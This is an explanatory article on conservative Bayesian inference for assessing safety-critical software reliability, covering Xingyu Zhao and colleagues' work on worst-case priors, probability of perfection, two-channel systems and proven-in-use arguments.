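# Xingyu Zhao's work on conservative Bayesian inference for software reliability claims

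## How conservative Bayesian inference supports a reliability claim

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for assessing software whose failure could kill people or do great damage, such as the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. An assessor states a few beliefs about the software that the evidence can justify, adds test results, and draws the least favourable conclusion consistent with both. If that conclusion meets the safety requirement, so does every other conclusion the beliefs and results allow.

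Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist, was not a co-author. He came to the method as a doctoral student at City University London's Centre for Software Reliability, supervised by Bev Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield. His thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), applied CBI to the claim that a simple program will never fail. He later worked at Heriot-Watt University and then at the University of Liverpool, according to Liverpool's *Dr Xingyu Zhao* page, and kept publishing with the City group from both places. In 2026 he became a full professor at Wuhan University, according to its *Xingyu Zhao* page. Researchers at City also work on CBI without him. Salako and Muhammad (2026),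 in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extended it to operating records that lack detail about past failures.

### Failure probability and the reach of testing

Software reliability involves probability because nobody knows in advance which inputs will trigger a failure or when those inputs will occur. Some engineers once concluded that probabilities did not apply to software, because it does not wear out and a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. For a system that acts only when called upon, engineers express the uncertainty as the probability of failure on demand (pfd). This is the chance that the system fails on a demand chosen at random according to the operational profile, which is the set of probabilities with which different demands occur in real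 use. The same program can therefore have different pfds in different plants.

The direct way to estimate a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is to draw test demands at random from the operational profile and count the failures. If the pfd is x and the demands are independent, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − x)ⁿ. With x = 10⁻³, that chance drops to 1% at about 4,600 demands, so 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% classical confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ or better. The calculation also assumes a perfect oracle, meaning that the person or program checking the test results never misses a failure.

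Testing can reach such numbers for modest targets but not for extreme ones. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, cite the UK European Pressurised Reactor (UK EPR), for which the claimed pfd of the combined control and instrumentation safety systems is 10⁻⁹. Supporting that claim by the same calculation would take some 4.6 billion failure-free demands, or about 146 years of testing at one demand per second. Long before the testing ended, doubts about whether the tests match operation and whether the oracle caught every failure would outweigh any confidence gained from more failure-free demands. To support strong claims, an assessor therefore needs other evidence, such as the quality of the design and of its verification.

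### Why a full prior is hard to justify

Bayesian inference can combine the two kinds of evidence. The assessor gives the unknown pfd a probability distribution, the prior, which expresses beliefs held before the tests. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution after the tests, by multiplying the weight of each possible pfd value by the chance of the observed results if that value were true, and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.

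Confidence has different meanings in classical and Bayesian inference. Classical 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ means that a system with a worse pfd would have had at most a 1% chance of passing the tests. Bayesian 99% confidence means that there is a 99% probability that the pfd is 10⁻³ or better. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) stress how different the two notions are, and compare the test lengths required for each only because people base decisions on either one.

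The prior is hard to specify because a complete one assigns a probability to each of infinitely many ranges of pfd values. In some medical applications an analyst can draw on a large body of past data, but Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that such data are meagre or missing for safety-critical software. Assessors often choose a family of distributions that makes the algebra easy, usually the Beta family, and fit one to the little they know. The fitted distribution matches that knowledge at a point or two, and its shape determines all the other probabilities. If no failures are observed, the conclusion can depend heavily on that shape, whereas plentiful failure data would soon outweigh it.

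*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much a reliability claim can depend on the details of the prior. Under a uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands justify a probability of about 99% that the next 46 demands will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The least favourable prior with those three probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands for the same conclusion, about ten times as many.

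The gap is large because a uniform prior puts 99% of its weight on pfd values above 0.01, which a few hundred successful tests all but rule out. An assessor who uses this prior to express ignorance is still relying on a substantive assumption about the pfd. The other 42,000 demands are necessary unless the assessor could have justified that assumption.

### The procedure and an example

An assessor who uses CBI starts with a few stated probabilities instead of a full prior. There may be only one, such as "I am 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than 10⁻⁴", which verification results or experience with similar products might support. Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement. The assessor considers all of them, updates each with the test results, calculates the quantity relevant to the claim from each posterior, and reports the worst value.

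Nobody can check every allowed prior one at a time, so the mathematical core of each CBI study is a theorem that identifies the worst-case prior, the one that gives the least favourable result (or a limit that the allowed priors approach). This prior is usually very simple, with all its probability on a few points.

The assessor quoted above has prior confidence c = 0.9 that the pfd is ε = 10⁻⁴ or better, and wants to claim a pfd of p = 10⁻³ or better after n tests with no failures. The worst case is the prior distribution, consistent with this confidence, that gives the claim the least support after those tests.

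The adversary must place a probability of 0.9 somewhere between 0 and 10⁻⁴. All of it supports the claim, so the adversary puts it at 10⁻⁴, the value in that range least likely to survive testing, where the tests strengthen the claim as little as possible. The remaining 0.1 may go anywhere above 10⁻⁴. It would still support the claim if placed between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and the first few successful demands would almost eliminate it if placed near 1. It does the most harm just above 10⁻³, because the values there are the most likely to survive the tests of all those that contradict the claim. Zhao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem in 2019 for miles driven by autonomous vehicles, and the same argument applies to demands. They first show that any allowed prior gives the same posterior confidence as some three-point prior, then that moving the middle point's probability to the right-hand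 point can only lower that confidence, and finally they move the two remaining points to the positions that minimise it.

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior confidence in the claim:

c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Before any tests, the confidence is 90%. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the point at 10⁻⁴ keeps about 90% of its original weight and the point at 10⁻³ keeps only 37%, so the confidence rises to 95.7%. It reaches 99% after about 2,660 demands, compared with 4,600 for the classical test. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor with 50% prior confidence in 10⁻⁴ would need about 5,100 demands to reach 99%, more than the classical test requires.

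The saving also disappears as the claim moves closer to the bound in the prior belief, as the same formula shows for the assessor who starts at 90%:

| Claimed bound on the pfd | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence, CBI | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence, classical |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,660 | 4,600 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 24,000 | 23,000 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 48,000 | 31,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | no number is enough | 46,000 |

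In the last row, for a claim at 10⁻⁴ itself, the worst-case prior puts probability 0.9 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.1 just above it. A system at either point has practically the same chance of passing any number of tests, so the confidence stays at 90% however long testing runs. For a claim stricter than 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because the prior may put the whole 0.9 at exactly 10⁻⁴, where the system fails the claim.

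This happens because the assessor has not stated how the 0.9 is divided among values below 10⁻⁴, so CBI assumes the most pessimistic division. The result can look absurd, since a million successes ought to persuade anyone that the pfd is very small. The assessor can avoid it by adding a belief that evidence can support, such as some probability that the program contains no faults.

### The reasoning at Sizewell B

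The jump in the example, from fair confidence in 10⁻⁴ to a claim of 10⁻³, goes back to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The licensing depended partly on the software of the reactor's primary protection system. The original requirement was a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but nuclear industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported it with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Bishop and colleagues recall an informal argument from that time that anyone reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴ could claim only 10⁻³ and treat that number as true in the calculations for the plant. They set out to discover whether such an argument is ever sound.

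Their target differed slightly from the one in the example. They wanted a single number for a plant calculation, the probability that the system fails on the next randomly chosen demand. This equals the mean of the assessor's distribution for the probability of failure on demand (pfd). If an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y, the remaining x is the assessor's doubt. Before any testing, the worst-case prior puts probability 1 − x at y and probability x at a pfd of 1, which means a system that always fails. The mean of this prior, x + y − xy, is the number to use in the plant calculation.

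The sum includes the assessor's doubt in full, so the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in a belief about 10⁻⁴ to justify using 10⁻³. The Sizewell argument therefore fails at any ordinary level of confidence if it rests on judgement alone. Bishop and colleagues judged the bound too conservative for practical use.

Failure-free tests quickly lower the bound. A single success rules out a pfd of 1, so the most pessimistic pfd to assign to the remaining doubt falls to a value that depends on n, the number of failure-free demands. With 99% prior confidence in a pfd of 0.0005, the bound starts at 0.0105 and falls to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands and 0.000504 after 1,000. It never goes below 0.0005, for the reason given in the example. The informal argument can therefore hold, provided that the assessor adds a record of representative, failure-free operation to the expert judgement.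 At Sizewell, extensive statistical testing later supported the 10⁻³ figure, but only after the regulators had licensed the reactor.

### Conservative with respect to what

The two calculations put the doubt in different places because the worst case depends on the quantity being calculated. Suppose again that the assessor has 90% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ before testing, and then sees 1,000 failure-free demands. For confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, the worst place for the remaining 0.1 of probability is just above 10⁻³. For the probability of failure on the next demand, it is about 1.14 × 10⁻³. For the probability that the next 1,000 demands all succeed, it is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, and that probability is then guaranteed to be at least 88%.

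Salako and Muhammad solved the third kind of problem in general form. Their assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and states a probability for each. The claim concerns the next m demands, after k successes and possibly some failures. They proved that the worst-case prior gathers the probability of each interval at a single point, and that nearly all these points are ends of their intervals. With no failures there is one exception, a value y* that satisfies

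φ* = (1 − y*)ᵐ(m + k)/k

where φ* is the guaranteed probability of m further successes. Intervals below y* have their probability at the upper end and intervals above it at the lower end, so that everything crowds as close to y* as the stated beliefs permit. The intuition is the adversary's again. A very small pfd poses little threat to the next m demands, and a large one would have shown itself in the first k. The most damaging value lies between. When failures have occurred there is also a value that repels probability, and the formula grows longer, but the worst-case prior remains a short list of points. Earlier CBI papers had mostly solved such problems case by case. The general result reduces the search for the worst prior to finding the roots of equations.

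Salako and Muhammad conclude from this that conservatism in CBI is "relative, not absolute". A prior is conservative for a particular claim, given particular observations and a particular statistical model, and an assessor who changes any of these must find the worst case again. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against using the worst-case prior for one measure to calculate another, because any resulting error is optimistic. The error can be large, especially when there is little evidence. Before testing, the worst-case prior for confidence in a bound of 10⁻³ puts probability 0.9 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.1 just above 10⁻³, which gives a probability of failure on the next demand of 0.00019. The true worst case for that measure is 0.1, about 500 times higher. After 1,000 successes, the two answers differ by less than 1%.

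Dependence on the statistical model is harder to notice. The reasoning so far assumes that each demand succeeds or fails independently of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this assumption too, and found that a long run of successes can then lower confidence.

The mathematics of CBI is related to robust Bayesian analysis, which statisticians developed in the early 1990s. Both methods work with a collection of priors, but for different purposes. In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst calculates the lowest and highest posterior values that the collection allows, and a narrow gap between them shows that ignorance about the prior matters little. A safety assessor who uses CBI needs only the unfavourable value, because the system is acceptable if that value meets the requirement, however wide the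 gap.

Ordinary Bayesian inference with a full prior is a limiting case of conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad show that if an assessor divides the range of pfd values ever more finely and takes each interval's probability from a single Beta distribution, the worst-case answer converges to the answer given by using that distribution as the full prior.

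## Claims that software will never fail

An assessor who wants to claim a pfd stricter than the bound in the prior needs a further belief, for instance that the program may have no dangerous faults. Researchers call such a program perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its stated environment. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, preferred this word to "correct" because engineers judge correctness against a detailed specification, which may be wrong. Perfection requires only that critical failures never happen. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, so the assessor states a probability of perfection, θ, or its complement, the probability of non-perfection (pnp).

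### Why an assessor might claim perfection

The operator of a protection system usually cares about its whole service life. To be 99% sure that a system will survive 100 demands, an assessor needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, and for 10,000 demands, about 10⁻⁶. Zhao and colleagues cite figures showing that the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights by 2013. To be 99% sure that a critical system on those aircraft would survive that many flights, an assessor would need a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. A probability of perfection does not depend on the number of demands, so an assessor who is 99% confident that a program is perfect is at least 99% confident that it will survive any number of them.

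The two claims also need different evidence. Someone who claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ concedes that the program probably has faults but asserts that they will almost never cause a failure, which is hard to believe of any particular program. To support a claim of perfection, developers can point to a design simple enough for its builders to get right, and to a formal proof that the code does what it should. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the usual checks on flight software make most sense as evidence of perfection.

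### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Perfection is also useful in assessing a 1-out-of-2 system, which has two channels and fails only if both fail on the same demand. Experiments with several versions of the same program have shown that it is unsafe to multiply the channels' pfds, for example to claim 10⁻⁶ for the system when each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and the other channel is more likely than usual to fail too.

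Littlewood and Rushby found a way round the problem for systems with one complex channel and one very simple one. One of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, where the primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and nobody thought it plausible to call the software faultless. The hardware backup is much simpler. With A as the complex channel and B as the simple one, their result is

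system pfd ≤ pfdA × pnpB

where pfdA is the pfd of channel A and pnpB is the probability that channel B is not perfect.

The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the system's pfd is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. For an assessor who knows pfdA and pnpB, these two events are independent. Whether B is imperfect is settled before the demand arises, so learning that it is doesn't change the probability that A fails on that demand, whereas learning that B had failed would suggest that the demand could be a hard one. The assessor can therefore multiply the two probabilities, and a pfd of 10⁻³ for A with a pnp of 10⁻² for B gives a bound of 10⁻⁵ on the system's pfd.

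Real assessors are unsure of both numbers, and their doubts may be linked. For example, failures of A during testing might suggest that the developers misread requirements that B shares. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability that some common mistake defeats both channels. They set it at 10⁻⁵, in line with a recommended limit on such claims in the British nuclear industry. The system in the example then has a pfd of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from the common mistake.

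Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, do not need this extra term. Their assessor gives a bound on each quantity and a level of confidence in each bound, but does not have to state how the doubts are related. If the assessor is 95% confident that pfdA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pnpB is below 10⁻², the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷, the product of the two bounds. The product of the two quantities can exceed 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of them exceeds its bound, and the probability of that is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, however the doubts are related.

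This rule works for confidence in a bound but not for the probability of failure on the next demand. The same beliefs guarantee only that this probability is no higher than about 0.05, because in the worst case the whole 5% of doubt falls on a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues had found the same problem with a single channel. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that the figure falls to 10⁻⁵ or less if the assessor is also certain that pfdA is no worse than 10⁻³ and pnpB no worse than 10⁻¹.

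### How far tests can support perfection

Assessors can estimate pfdA from tests, but these results gave them no way to find pnpB. In 2015 Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, Povyakalo and David Wright, asked how much failure-free testing can add to a belief in perfection. Their assessor states a probability θ that the program is perfect and a probability x that its pfd is y or more. The remaining probability, 1 − θ − x, is that the pfd lies somewhere between zero and y.

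In the worst-case prior, x sits exactly at y, the value in its range most likely to survive testing. The remainder sits as close to zero as possible. A program there is imperfect, and so counts against the claim, yet it passes practically any number of tests. After n failure-free demands, the posterior probability of perfection is

θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ]

The numerator is the weight on a perfect program, which passes every test. The denominator is that weight plus the weight on a failure probability just above zero, which also does not shrink, and the weight at y, which shrinks with each successful test.

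With θ = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, confidence in perfection rises from 0.9 to 0.929 after 1,000 successful demands and to 0.9474 after 10,000. Further successes bring it closer to 0.9/0.95, which also rounds to 0.9474, but never above it. The tests nearly eliminate the 5% of probability at y but do not reduce the 5% just above zero, because no feasible number of tests can distinguish a program that never fails from one that fails once in 10¹⁵ demands.

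The ceiling depends on how bad the assessor expects an imperfect program to be. If x is 0.01 and θ is still 0.9, the ceiling drops to 0.909, because more of the doubt then falls on pfds too close to zero for tests to rule out. At the other extreme, an assessor might be sure that any imperfect program would have a pfd of at least 0.001. Then x is 0.1, none of the doubt falls on pfds next to zero, and 10,000 successes raise confidence to 0.999995. Zhao and colleagues do not think anyone could reasonably be so sure, and they call their general result disappointing.

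### Ruling out some priors

They then asked whether a reasonable person could hold the worst-case prior at all. That prior puts lumps of probability on exact non-zero values, and few people have grounds for believing there is a 5% chance that the pfd is exactly 0.001. Zhao and colleagues proposed a smooth curve for the non-zero part of the prior, using the Beta family as an illustration. On the same inputs, this change alone raises confidence after 10,000 demands only from 0.9474 to 0.9476, because the Beta family includes U-shaped curves that imitate the lumps by concentrating probability near zero and one.

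Once they also excluded the U shapes, leaving only curves with a single peak, the guaranteed confidence rose to 0.9929 after 10,000 demands and 0.9992 after 100,000. It now approaches certainty as testing continues. The worst curve appears to be one that is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. They found it by numerical search and believed that it was the true worst case, but they could not prove it. For this curve, the posterior probability of perfection is

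θ / [θ + (1 − θ) b/(b + n)]

where b, the second parameter of the Beta distribution, is about 693 on these inputs. Over a long run of tests, the remaining doubt therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The improvement comes entirely from an added belief that the assessor must accept before seeing the test results. This belief is stronger than it looks, because under this curve an imperfect program has only about a 0.07% chance of a pfd below 10⁻⁶. Choosing the curve therefore nearly rules out the tiny failure probabilities that caused the problem.

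Zhao and colleagues did not know whether a single peak would be enough without the Beta family. It would not be, because a curve can peak so close to zero that nearly all of the 5% probability lies there, and then stay low and flat up to one. The guaranteed confidence after 10,000 demands is then back at about 0.947. They accepted that a regulator might reasonably reject the Beta family as too restrictive. In later work, they turned to the operating record of earlier, similar systems for support.

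### Quasi-perfection

Another approach is to stop distinguishing software that never fails from software that almost never fails, because tests cannot separate the two. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, call a program quasi-perfect if its pfd is no more than ε, a value so small that failure is unlikely over the whole life of the system or fleet. For example, a reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ gives it a 99% chance of meeting all 100 demands, so 10⁻⁴ would be a sensible ε for that plant.

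Let pA be channel A's pfd and pB the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect. The bound on the system's pfd has a part for each possibility:

- If B is not quasi-perfect, the worst assumption is again that it fails whenever A does. A's failure on a given demand is independent of B's general quality, as before, so this case contributes at most pA·pB.
- If B is quasi-perfect, which has probability 1 − pB, the system cannot fail more often than B does. Its pfd is then at most ε, and this case contributes at most ε(1 − pB).

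Together they give

system pfd ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA·pB

When ε = 0, this is the Littlewood–Rushby bound. When ε is larger, the bound is still ε even if B is certain to be quasi-perfect. The bound doesn't assume that A reduces the risk in that case, because the two channels might fail on the same few demands.

In return, testing can again increase confidence in the claim. The worst-case prior now places the probability that counts against the claim just above ε, and a run of successes longer than about 1/ε demands can reduce it substantially. The assessor still needs some prior belief in exact perfection, because testing would not increase confidence based on a belief in quasi-perfection alone, just as confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ stayed at 90% in the earlier example.

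Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with ε = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence that pA is at most 10⁻⁴. They treat the probability of perfection as the unknown share of perfect programs among those B's development process could produce. The assessor states a lower bound on this share with 95% confidence, and is also 95% confident that at least 7% of such programs have a pfd worse than 0.0014. They based these figures loosely on an experiment with 27 versions of a program, six of which never failed in testing, which gives the 0.22 in the table. The three 5% doubts add up to 15%, so each bound on the system's pfd holds with at least 85% confidence.

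| Lower bound on the share of perfect programs | Failure-free demands on B | System pfd, using perfection | System pfd, using quasi-perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.22 | 10⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 | 10⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 | 10⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The bounds that use perfection stop improving by 10⁵ failure-free demands, whereas the quasi-perfection bounds keep falling, almost to ε by 10⁷. In the third row, the older method does better. Both methods are conservative, so an assessor can calculate both bounds and use the lower one. Ten million representative tests is a lot, however, and Zhao and colleagues concede that the gain is modest for the numbers likely in practice.

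A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors who would not state a full prior would be any more willing to state a few points of it, since the legal consequences of a mistake would be the same. The authors replied that the task was still difficult but much smaller than stating a full prior. They added that an assessor who cannot supply even these beliefs should decline to make the claim.

### Popov's objection

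Peter Popov, who works at the same City centre, objects in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (2021) that colleagues there had modelled the two-channel system as a black box. An assessor using a black-box model records only whether the whole system failed, so a demand on which only one channel fails counts the same as one on which neither fails. With a white-box model, the assessor distinguishes four outcomes: both channels succeed, only A fails, only B fails, or both fail.

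Popov built a white-box model on Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions, including the one that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. He then worked out how each kind of failure changes the assessor's beliefs:

- **B fails, alone or together with A.** The probability that B is perfect drops to zero, and the system is then only as reliable as A. If B fails alone, an assessor with a black-box model counts a success and becomes more confident in the system.
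- **Only A fails.** The probability that B is perfect jumps to one. By assumption, an imperfect B would have failed on that demand too. It did not, so it must be perfect.

Nobody would accept the second conclusion in practice, since everyone expects A to fail occasionally. In Popov's numerical example, A has an expected pfd of about 10⁻³ and B has a 50% chance of being perfect. A single failure of A in 5,000 tests raises the probability that B is perfect to 100%.

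The models' results also differ when neither channel fails in 5,000 tests, with the black-box model giving the more optimistic result. An imperfect B could fail on exactly the same demands as A. If A never fails in the tests, neither does this B, so the absence of failures is no evidence that B is perfect, but the black-box calculation treats it as evidence. Popov concludes that the conservative model is brittle and doubts that it suits practical assessment.

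Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, but only as a worst case for deriving their inequality, which still holds if B sometimes succeeds where A fails. If an assessor instead puts this pessimistic assumption into the prior as a real belief about B and then updates on the joint results, the conclusion is optimistic.

An assessor can avoid this by keeping a separate record for each channel and combining the two claims with the Littlewood–Povyakalo rule. A failure of A then worsens the figure for pfdA and does not count in B's favour. A failure of B cannot be overlooked, because Littlewood and Rushby require the whole channel to be replaced if testing reveals even one failure. Popov's criticism applies in full to an assessor who records only the number of system failures.

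## Using the record of earlier and similar systems

A company that builds safety systems often argues that its new system deserves trust because similar systems it built with the same methods have run for years without failing. Passengers reason this way when they board a new type of aircraft from Boeing or Airbus. The argument could help support claims that a program is perfect. Testing a single program raises confidence in such a claim only up to a limit, but the record of other programs is evidence of how often the developer gets a program completely right.

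In 2018 Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and Wright, put this argument into mathematical form. They believed they were the first to do so for claims of perfection.

### Learning about a development process

As in their work on quasi-perfection, they treat building a program as drawing one at random from those a development process could produce. These programs differ in their pfds, and a share θ of them is perfect. The next program will therefore be perfect with probability θ, and 1 − θ is the pnp that Littlewood and Rushby need for their bound on a two-channel system.

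The evidence is that k products of the process have each handled n demands without a failure. Nobody can tell which of them are perfect. Zhao and colleagues write R for the probability that a program drawn from the process is imperfect and yet passes all n:

R = ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp, taken over p > 0

Here f describes how the process spreads the remaining probability, 1 − θ, over pfds greater than zero. A program passes either because it is perfect or because it is imperfect and lucky, so its chance of passing is θ + R. The chance that k independently drawn programs all pass is

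(θ + R)ᵏ

The assessor therefore does not have to describe f, which hardly anyone could do. Two processes with the same θ and R are equally likely to produce the record, even if they differ in other ways. The number of demands, n, matters only through R, which shrinks as n grows.

A simplified version of the model, in which every imperfect program has a pfd of exactly 0.001, shows why the number of products matters so much. The assessor starts with a doubt of 0.05 that θ is at least 0.9. Ten products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduce the doubt to 0.0205, and a million demands each would give the same figure. Fifty products with 10,000 demands each reduce it to 0.0005. Longer tests add almost nothing because an imperfect program in this version almost never survives 10,000 demands, whereas each further product is a new sample from the process.

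### When a clean record increases doubt

In the full model, the assessor needs beliefs about R as well as θ. Suppose the assessor gives a 5% probability to θ being below 0.9 and a 5% probability to R being below 0.09. Ten products without a failure would then raise the worst-case probability that θ is below 0.9 from 5% to 5.7%, and fifty would raise it to 8.4%.

The worst-case prior behind this result contains three possible processes:

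| Share of perfect programs, θ | Imperfect programs that pass, R | Prior probability | Chance that one product passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| just below 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | almost 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The process in the top row falls just short of the claim, but its imperfect programs are so reliable that practically all of them pass the tests. The other two processes meet the claim exactly but produce some programs that would fail. Each success therefore shifts probability towards the top-row process, the only one that contradicts the claim. Zhao and colleagues show that this happens whatever numbers the assessor chooses for these two beliefs.

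The cause is again that the assessor has specified too little, saying that θ is probably at least 0.9 but not that it might be much higher. The worst-case prior can therefore make all the processes almost equally good at producing perfect programs. They then differ only in how reliable their imperfect programs are, so that is all the assessor can learn about from the record.

### A firm limit on R

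Zhao and colleagues add two beliefs. The assessor gives a 5% probability to θ lying between 0.9 and 0.99, which leaves 90% for values of 0.99 or more. The assessor is also certain that R is below some limit, such as 0.0095. Imperfect programs from a process with θ just below 0.9 can no longer go undetected, because about 9% of the process's products would fail the tests. The chance that ten of its products all pass is 0.39, compared with at least 0.90 for a process in which 99% of programs are perfect.

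With these beliefs, and a 5% probability that R is below 0.009, the doubt that θ is at least 0.9 falls from 0.05 to 0.021 after ten products and to 0.0005 after fifty. Together, the two statements about R make the assessor 95% sure that it lies between 0.009 and 0.0095, and it is hard to imagine evidence for such precision. The lower figure hardly matters, though, since without it the doubt would still fall to 0.023 after ten products and 0.0008 after fifty. The upper limit is essential. If the assessor can only set it at 0.0999, ten clean products again raise the doubt slightly, to 0.052.

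Even a good limit on R gives much less support to a stricter claim. Under the same beliefs, the worst-case doubt that θ is at least 0.99 falls only from 0.1 to 0.072 after ten clean products and to 0.055 after fifty. A far longer record would raise it again, because the worst-case prior includes a process with θ just below 0.99 whose products pass slightly more often than those of processes that meet the claim. The assessor can become very sure that the pnp is at most 0.1, but that bound reduces the claimed pfd of a two-channel system only tenfold.

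### Negotiating over the numbers

Zhao and colleagues imagine a regulator and a licensee, the company that holds a nuclear plant's operating licence, using the model to settle a disagreement. The two agree on the claim that θ is at least 0.9 and on the other thresholds, but the licensee's doubts about them are 5% and the regulator's are 10%. The licensee is certain that R is below 0.0095, and the regulator that it is below 0.0098. After 50 products without a failure, the licensee's doubt about the claim is 0.0005 and the regulator's is 0.0012, so the remaining disagreement matters little.

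The outcome changes if the licensee and regulator disagree widely about the limit on R. With a limit of 0.0091 for the licensee and 0.098 for the regulator, and everything else as before, the licensee's doubt is still 0.0005, but the regulator's rises from 0.1 to 0.110 after seeing 50 successful products. Starting with more doubt about the claim itself raises the final doubt far less. A regulator who started with a doubt of 0.5 but accepted a limit of 0.0098 would end at 0.011.

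Zhao and colleagues chose these numbers only for illustration. They see it as an advantage that the licensee has to show which beliefs support the claim and that the regulator can challenge each belief separately.

### Which products count

The model assumes that the earlier products and the new one are independent draws from the same process. Zhao and colleagues find this most convincing for a product line that one team develops with the same methods, checks and working conditions. But products in a line often share code, so their clean records are partly the same evidence counted several times. A wider group, such as all programs of a certain size written to a certain standard, contains more products but is harder to defend. The assessor may know that this developer is better or worse than average, may distrust some companies' failure reports, or may have heard only of the successes.

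Few developers have built close to 50 comparable safety systems, and nobody would build more just to test the process. An assessor can get a larger k by counting a single product's installations in many similar plants. The model then concerns the probability that the product never fails in a randomly chosen plant. The assessor cannot use that probability in the two-channel bound, because that bound needs both channels' figures for the same plant.

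The products must also have the same n, because R is defined for a particular number of demands. Since real records differ in length, the assessor has to use the shortest record's length for every product or leave out the product with that record. Judging R is harder still, because it equals (1 − θ) times the chance that an imperfect program passes n demands, and people are poor at estimating such conditional probabilities. Zhao and colleagues left this problem open, although their most useful results depend on a firm upper limit for R.

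### "Proven in use"

Engineers more often have a record of one earlier system than of fifty. Safety standards allow them to use it in a "proven in use" argument, which treats past operation as evidence for a system. Schäbe and Braband (2015) explain in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that engineers need such arguments when they move an existing product to an environment it was not designed for. Yet the international standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation only for an identical system under identical conditions. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), even the compiled program must be identical, so a developer who retrains a machine-learning component can no longer use its earlier record.

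In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, and the old record remains somewhat relevant, though it is difficult to say how relevant. Regulators in several industries already rely on a related idea. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent", and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither rule specifies how much an assessor may conclude from a belief that the new system is no worse.

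### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, expressed that belief as a single probability. Zhao and Strigini were the other two authors. Their assessor states, for example,

P(pfd of new system ≤ pfd of old system) = 0.9

and also has 99% confidence that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001. They calculate the worst-case probability that the new system fails on its next demand.

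If the old system is within its bound and the new one is no worse, then the new one is within the bound too. The probability that both conditions hold is at least 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. The worst-case prior assigns probability 0.89 to both systems having a pfd of exactly 0.001, and the remaining 0.11 to the new system always failing. Before any tests, the probability of failure on the next demand is therefore 0.111.

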